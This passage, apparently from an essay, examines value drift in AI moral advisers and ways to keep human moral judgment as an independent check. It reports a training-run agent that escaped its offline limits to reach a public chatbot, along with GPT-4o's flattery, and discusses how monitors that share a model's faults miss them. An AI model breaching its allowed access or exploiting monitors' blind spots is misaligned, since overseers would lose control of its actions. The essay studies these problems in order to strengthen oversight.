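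Some of the teams inspected the model's internals with a technique that separates its activity into parts people can often interpret. Other researchers use internals to track a single trait over time. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and others compared a model's internal activity when it was told to flatter with its activity when it was told not to. The difference gives a direction, and they could then measure how far a round of training had moved the model along it. This could suit value drift well, since a developer could measure every update before anyone talked to the model. But researchers have to name the trait first, so the method could have helped with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 only if somebody had thought to check for it.

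Automated monitors work best when a system crosses a boundary that nobody has to interpret. Mint describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 that involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. During a training run, an AI agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. An automated monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. No person could watch thousands of agents closely enough to notice that quickly. But the monitor had a clear breach to detect, which it would not have with an adviser that gives promises slightly too little weight.

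### Shared faults

The obvious way to check an AI's moral advice at scale is to have another AI read it. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the second system can read millions of answers without getting bored. But it misses shared faults, which are errors common to both systems.

The GPT-4o update shows how this can happen even without a second AI. OpenAI trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested it partly by checking whether users liked it. Both the training and the test depended on users' preference for agreeable answers, so the test added little independent evidence and could hardly reveal that the training had gone too far.

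Different AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes, probably because they learn from much of the same text in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Shared mistakes about moral questions would be harder to count because, unlike these questions, they have no agreed answers.

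A mediocre judge whose faults differ from an AI adviser's can add more as a checker than an excellent judge with the same faults. In a hypothetical example, an AI adviser answers 10,000 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 100 wrong. An AI checker of the same make is wrong about 50 of those, so it catches the other 50. A second checker of the same make catches no more if it has the same faults. A person who is right only 80% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the machines', catches 40 of the 50 they all missed.

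But she also disagrees with the adviser on about 1,980 of the 9,900 questions it got right. Somebody has to sort through about 50 false alarms for each extra error she catches. Her disagreements are more useful for detecting that the adviser has changed, as the earlier model of disagreement rates described, than for correcting single answers.

### Handing over value judgments in real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing over their judgment to Claude in about 1.5 million conversations from its consumer version, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI systems read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe".

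One scale measures how far a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, which creates the possibility that its values will replace the user's own. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they published the study, gives these approximate rates in its summary:

| Level | What it means | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but stays in charge | 1 in 70 conversations |
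| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about one conversation in 50. Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, about 48,000 of them would be severe. The rates cover all conversations, including those about software and homework. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 8% showed moderate or severe potential for the AI to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

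At the moderate and severe levels, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. Claude most often judged the character of somebody in the user's life, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". The partner wasn't there to give another account, so only the user could correct Claude. If people generally treat advice on the questions that matter most to them this way, they aren't much of a safeguard against bad AI advice.

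The scale measures how far people hand over their judgment, regardless of whether the advice was bad. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and that each person must discover her own, so a definite moral verdict can count against Claude even if it is right. Enoch's narrator, who votes as Alon tells him, might well get a high score. Someone who thinks he is right to defer would see some of these conversations as good advice to people who needed it. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor deskilling is always harmful, and compare harmless deskilling to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation. They make an exception for skills that people need to judge and act by their own values, and moral competence is surely one of those.

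To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those in which users had handed over much of their judgment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against her own values, such as regret about sending a message Claude had written. So some people do notice bad advice once they see its results, though those who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

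Training on immediate ratings would therefore encourage users to hand over their judgment, while training on how they feel later might discourage it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that leads to an obvious quarrel. It would help less when the user wrongs someone else and stays satisfied, like the brother who underpays his sister and remains pleased with the price.

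The rated conversations may also contain an example of slow drift. From late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase was spread over several months, and Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the sort of people who leave ratings had changed. Nobody can settle this by reading one conversation, however good their moral judgment, because it takes a large store of old conversations, which the developer owns.

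Claude models in the study found thousands of these conversations, far more than people could have read. On a sample, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human raters' ratings. That is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. Claude was also rating Claude's conversations, so it may have overlooked verdicts that it would have given itself.

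Another AI checker in the study, a preference model, had no instructions to look for the problem and did much worse. Preference models predict which answer people will prefer, and developers often use them to steer a chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues generated 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. They drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that the preference model rated highest. If the model gave lower ratings to answers that took over the user's judgment, choosing from more answers should have made them rarer. Their share hardly changed, even though developers had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Opus 4.5 could pick out the same answers when researchers told it what to look for.

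### The failures nobody noticed

The Grok episodes don't establish that the public catches corrupted values within hours or days, because a list of known failures includes only those somebody noticed. If an insider had slightly changed how an assistant weighs promises and nobody had found out, that case would be missing from the list. The list also overrepresents quick discoveries, since a slow drift that began last year may not have been noticed yet. The companies also decide how much to disclose about faults they find privately, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

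A method ecologists use to count fish they can't see can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose users find 12 faults in an assistant, auditors working separately find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The auditors found half of the users' faults, so if the two searches are independent, they probably found about half of all the faults, which makes 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four remain undiscovered. But if there are 30 more faults too subtle for either group to find, the estimate is still 20, because the method can't account for faults that both groups are bound to miss.

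Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults, because they then know how many there are to find. Marks and colleagues tested their auditors this way. The AdviceAI experiments and the studies of flattery used much the same method with ordinary people. A developer could plant a small bias about promises in a test version of its assistant every few months and see whether the test suite, auditors or users found it first.

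## Ways to keep human moral competence while taking advice

People can take AI moral advice and still keep some ability to judge for themselves, but every way of doing so takes extra time or is less convenient. Human judgment can serve as a backup if the AI fails only if it is independent of the AI as well as skilled, and some of these methods preserve skill better than independence.

### Star sights and hand flying

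The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation after satellite positioning made it look obsolete, then brought it back. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon. According to a Navy text printed in Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*, the officer training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* dates the end of the full Academy course to the late 1990s, so shorter lessons may have continued until 2006.

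Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that ships' navigators began learning celestial navigation again in 2011. The Naval Academy resumed classroom teaching in the summer of 2015, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. The Navy also added the skill to its manual of core competencies for officers so that the requirement would last. In the official announcement, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) asks readers to imagine a ship thousands of miles out at sea whose navigation systems all fail. KSL adds that the Navy was worried about cyber attacks and had no backup.

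The U.S. Navy's new lessons are brief, and nearly 600 midshipmen get some practice on training cruises each summer, according to the Navy's magazine.

A ship's officer can use a sextant to check a satellite receiver, although a good sight at sea is accurate only to within a mile or two and the receiver to within a few metres. Falsifying the satellite signal doesn't affect the sextant reading, so the officer would notice if the receiver were 20 miles out, though not if it were 200 metres out. Moral judgment is probably also better at catching large errors in AI advice than small ones. But it is a less independent check, because talking to the AI can change people's judgment.

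Aviation regulators have tried to keep pilots from losing their manual flying skills. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. It had found an increase in manual handling errors and thought that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The alert is only advice, but a binding rule published that November gave airlines until March 2019 to start preparing pilots for rare emergencies by training them in certain manoeuvres flown by hand, such as slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings. For moral advice, a similar approach might mean settling small questions alone and occasionally working through a hard one unaided.

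### Advisers that ask questions

An adviser could also leave more of the judging to its user. In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe and endorse. It has no preset values and doesn't tell the user what to do. It supplies facts, points out vague terms, contradictions and signs of bias, and gives examples of how other people acted in similar situations. Mostly it asks questions, such as "What makes you think that?" It might ask the laptop seller whether he would feel free to back out if he were buying the laptop from his uncle.

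Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use an example about rain to explain the appeal of advisers that help people see things for themselves. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. If she looks, she no longer depends on his word. Landes and colleagues want AI advisers to work like pointing, as "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines". Such an adviser may still make claims, as long as users treat them as something to think about.

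People can learn in this way from an unreliable source. In another example, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has messed up her statistics, and the joke leads her to find a real mistake. A user who checks everything for herself is less exposed to the adviser's errors, but the adviser still chooses what to draw her attention to. An assistant that had come to favor the $300 could ask the seller what he would do with another $100 and never ask about his uncle. The seller might then trust his conclusion more than he would trust advice, because he would think he had reached it himself.

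Users may also not want to be questioned. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that thinking through a moral problem is tiring, and that an adviser must seem worth listening to without becoming an authority. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials of similar designs in education. In one small study, most users of a Socratic chatbot disengaged, and they did worse on an immediate test than users of a chatbot that simply answered questions. In a two-year trial, a tutor designed to coach students produced small gains, no greater than those from ordinary practice software.

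A supportive AI improved moral reasoning in a group experiment reported in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025). The experiment asked 217 university students whether a self-driving car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course, or choose at random. They discussed the question by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while in others the third member was secretly GPT-5, acting as either a supportive teammate or a contrarian one. With the supportive AI, an average of 86% of a student's claims came with a reason or a qualification, compared with 76% in the all-human groups and 77% with the contrarian AI.

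The students who had talked to an AI did not give reliably more complex justifications when they later explained their choices alone. About a fifth of all participants changed their minds, with no clear difference between the groups. The 86% includes any claim that came with a reason, whether or not the reason was good. Most students didn't realise that one teammate was an AI, and a teammate they knew was an AI might have a different effect.

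The discussions with an AI also shifted less between moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. That may help a group that keeps drifting off topic, but it could make people's moral thinking less independent. If the same AI joined discussions across a country, people might give more reasons for a narrower range of views.

### Feedback on how people use advice

Another option is to leave the adviser as it is and tell users how they have been using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people in the UK, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The AI assistant gave a full answer only when explicitly asked. After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. Others earned ten points for a correct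 answer if they had asked for no help or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

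The feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, while the points had no detectable effect on either. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too in 70% of cases without feedback and 56% with it. The evidence for better test scores is weak, because the researchers tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted and their 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. People with the AI alone also did almost as well on the test as those who never had it, so there was little harm for the feedback to undo.

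A moral version might show the seller that he has asked for a verdict in nine conversations in a row without once giving his own view. That could get him to practise more, but it would do little for his independence if the AI still chose the considerations he practised with.

### Weighing the advice and judging first

Lange holds that an AI's answer should add to the user's own reasons without replacing them, which philosophers call a total-evidence view. How much difference this makes depends on how good the adviser is. In the earlier example, the AI is right 99% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 891 to 1, and when they disagree, the odds are still 11 to 1 in the AI's favor. Unless she has a special reason to doubt the AI, she should follow it in both cases, so weighing the two views changes her confidence but not her decision.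 Weighing them can still help her, because a disagreement gives her a reason to wait, ask a friend or choose something she can undo.

Lange's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns factual expertise, such as medical diagnosis. He thinks few current AI systems easily qualify for the deference he describes, because they would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to see when not to trust them. AI systems that give moral advice would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions.

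The odds above also hold only if she formed her view independently. If she reads the advice before consulting her own reasons, she may count the AI's opinion twice, and then 891 to 1 will be far too high. A simple precaution is to judge first and consult afterwards. The seller, for example, takes a minute to write "keep the promise, he's counting on it" before he opens the app.

Judging first gives the seller practice and some independence in that one decision, though it cannot undo ten years of influence on how he judges. Maier and colleagues cite research in which prompting people to reason for themselves helped them evaluate AI advice more critically. But Wolff found that people often drop their first decision when advice opposes it, so the seller should keep his note even if he changes his mind.

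### Checking the adviser that did the training

An AI adviser that trains its users' moral judgment may improve that judgment but leave them less able to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 50 of 1,000 moral questions wrong. A woman who has never used it answers 80% of the questions correctly, including 40 of those 50. After the AI coaches her for a year, she answers 93% correctly, but she has picked up most of its mistakes and gets only 10 of the 50 right. She would now be a better person to ask for advice, but she catches only a quarter as many of the AI's mistakes as before.

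A person whom an AI has coached in moral judgment can still notice later changes in the AI. If someone corrupts it in April, she can compare its new answers with what she learned by March. A slow drift is more dangerous if the coaching continues, because each month's lessons move her standard along with the AI's. So people trained by an adviser can check it for sudden changes, but they will tend to miss faults it had while teaching them.

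Learning from several sources would help, especially from people who don't all use the same assistant. A developer could also freeze the coaching version so that it doesn't drift along with the adviser. Teaching habits of questioning would help more than teaching verdicts to memorise, because someone used to asking who will be worse off after a decision can use that question to find faults in the coach's own advice. Richardson and colleagues recommend that an assistant leave the framing of a problem to the user and point out ambiguities without settling them. This would at least stop the assistant from assuming that the laptop question is about money.

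### A fixed set of cases

To find out whether their judgment is changing, people need a record of what it was. A group could judge 100 cases without advice, store the answers, and judge the same cases again each year. The developer, or preferably an outsider, would put those cases to the AI at the same times. Comparing the results would narrow down what had changed:

| Change since the first round | Likely explanations |
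|---|---|
| The AI's answers moved and people's did not | An update made the AI better or worse |
| People's answers moved towards the AI's, which stayed the same | People learned from the AI, or it influenced them for the worse |
| Both moved in the same direction | People followed the AI as it changed, or moral opinion changed and the AI followed |

The stored answers matter most when people's judgments and the AI's have shifted together, because the two will still seem to agree as well as before. One person's answers would be a poor guide, since people are not perfectly consistent. But if 200 people judged the laptop case and the share in favor of keeping the promise fell from 70% to 55%, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

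People may remember their old answers, so the set should include new cases that raise the same issues. The organisers should keep the cases secret, or developers may train models on them. Old answers can also be wrong, as a slave-owning society's answers about slavery would be, so a departure from the baseline is only a reason to investigate.

No published trial seems to have tested this with moral judgment. Richardson and colleagues propose something similar for problem-solving in general, having people return to the same or a related problem weeks or months later. They also propose giving people a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, to see whether they notice. This could test whether people notice a moral problem, which ordinary dilemmas don't test because they state the problem. A tester could ask what a brother should pay for his sister's half of a house, and score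 whether people ask who looked after their mother.

### A small trained group

Training a few people to check AI advice for everyone else would take far less time than having everyone practice. An hour of practice a week for ten million adults takes 520 million hours a year, whereas a thousand full-time specialists would work about 1.7 million. The Navy likewise restored celestial navigation training for its ships' navigators before extending it to others.

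*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives some idea of what the training could involve. Prégent and Grinbaum run three-hour sessions for people such as engineers and members of research ethics committees. After half an hour of theory, participants spend 90 minutes on a realistic case in groups of up to seven. They identify ethical concerns, match them to standard requirements, choose practical measures and look for conflicts between requirements. They then compare their conclusions. One dilemma concerns a panicking user who asks a chatbot to keep their conversation private. The sessions teach people how to assess an AI project, which is useful for auditors, but three hours can't replace years of practice in judging moral questions.

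In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera argue that the people who use AI systems, chiefly soldiers, need trained judgment. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters as legitimate targets but miss a reason not to attack them. Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack the judgment to see such reasons, because nobody can reduce it to rules. This argument is weaker for language models, which learn a great deal that nobody has written down as rules. But Wood and Rebera also treat human judgment as a finite resource, which is a serious problem for a specialist reserve. A thousand people can't read millions of conversations, so they need tests and complaints to decide where to look. If the public lost its moral competence, many of the useful complaints would stop. Specialists also couldn't notice the facts that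 a user leaves out, such as the sister's six years of caring.

A small group of checkers is also easier to capture. A company could choose checkers who rarely object, or an attacker could bribe or mislead the group's members. Public funding and fixed terms would reduce this risk but not remove it.

People with the same training may also share blind spots. If each of 12 checkers has a 50% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 4,096. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is 1 in 2. Prégent and Grinbaum's trainees learn a common list of seven European requirements, including privacy, fairness and transparency. The list gives them a shared vocabulary, but nothing on it obviously covers a promise to an uncle.

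Finally, other people would have to accept the group's verdicts. If those people had lost their own moral competence, the credentials problem would apply to the checkers too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral reasoning, and that those who leave it to others are free-riding. Choosing some members by lot, as courts choose jurors, would make the group more representative and make it harder for anyone to gain control of it in advance. The group would also be less expert, because members would have less time to learn.

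### What a reserve is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much effort to put into preserving human moral skill. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone corrupts an AI adviser, and that a corrupted adviser does 100 units of harm a month until people detect it. Suppose also that detection takes one month with a reserve of people who have kept their moral skill, and 24 months without one. The expected harm from each year's risk is 2% × 100 × 1 = 2 units with the reserve and 2% × 100 × 24 = 48 units without it. The reserve therefore prevents 46 units of expected harm a year, and people should keep it if the burden of maintaining it is smaller than that.

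An independent machine detector lowers this value by catching some corruptions immediately:

| Machine detector | Expected harm without the reserve | Expected harm with the reserve | Value of the reserve per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 2 | 46 |
| Catches half | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| Catches 90% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

These figures assume that people find the corruptions a detector misses as quickly as they find the others. Machine detectors have done best on faults that someone had already described, so the faults they miss may be subtle, and people may miss them too. If people took 12 months to find what the 90% detector missed, the reserve would be worth only 2.4 units a year.

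The same method can compare keeping a specialist group in practice with keeping the whole population in practice. Without a machine detector, a group that finds corruption in three months is worth 42 units a year, 4 fewer than the population. The group is the better choice if it takes far fewer resources to maintain. But if whoever corrupts the adviser also captures the group half the time, the group is worth 21 units, 25 fewer than the population.

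False alarms can also change whether the reserve is worth having. If it wrongly reverses an improvement once every ten years, and each mistake loses 100 units, the average loss is 10 units a year. The reserve would still be well worth having without a machine detector, but it would do more harm than good alongside one that catches 90% of corruptions.
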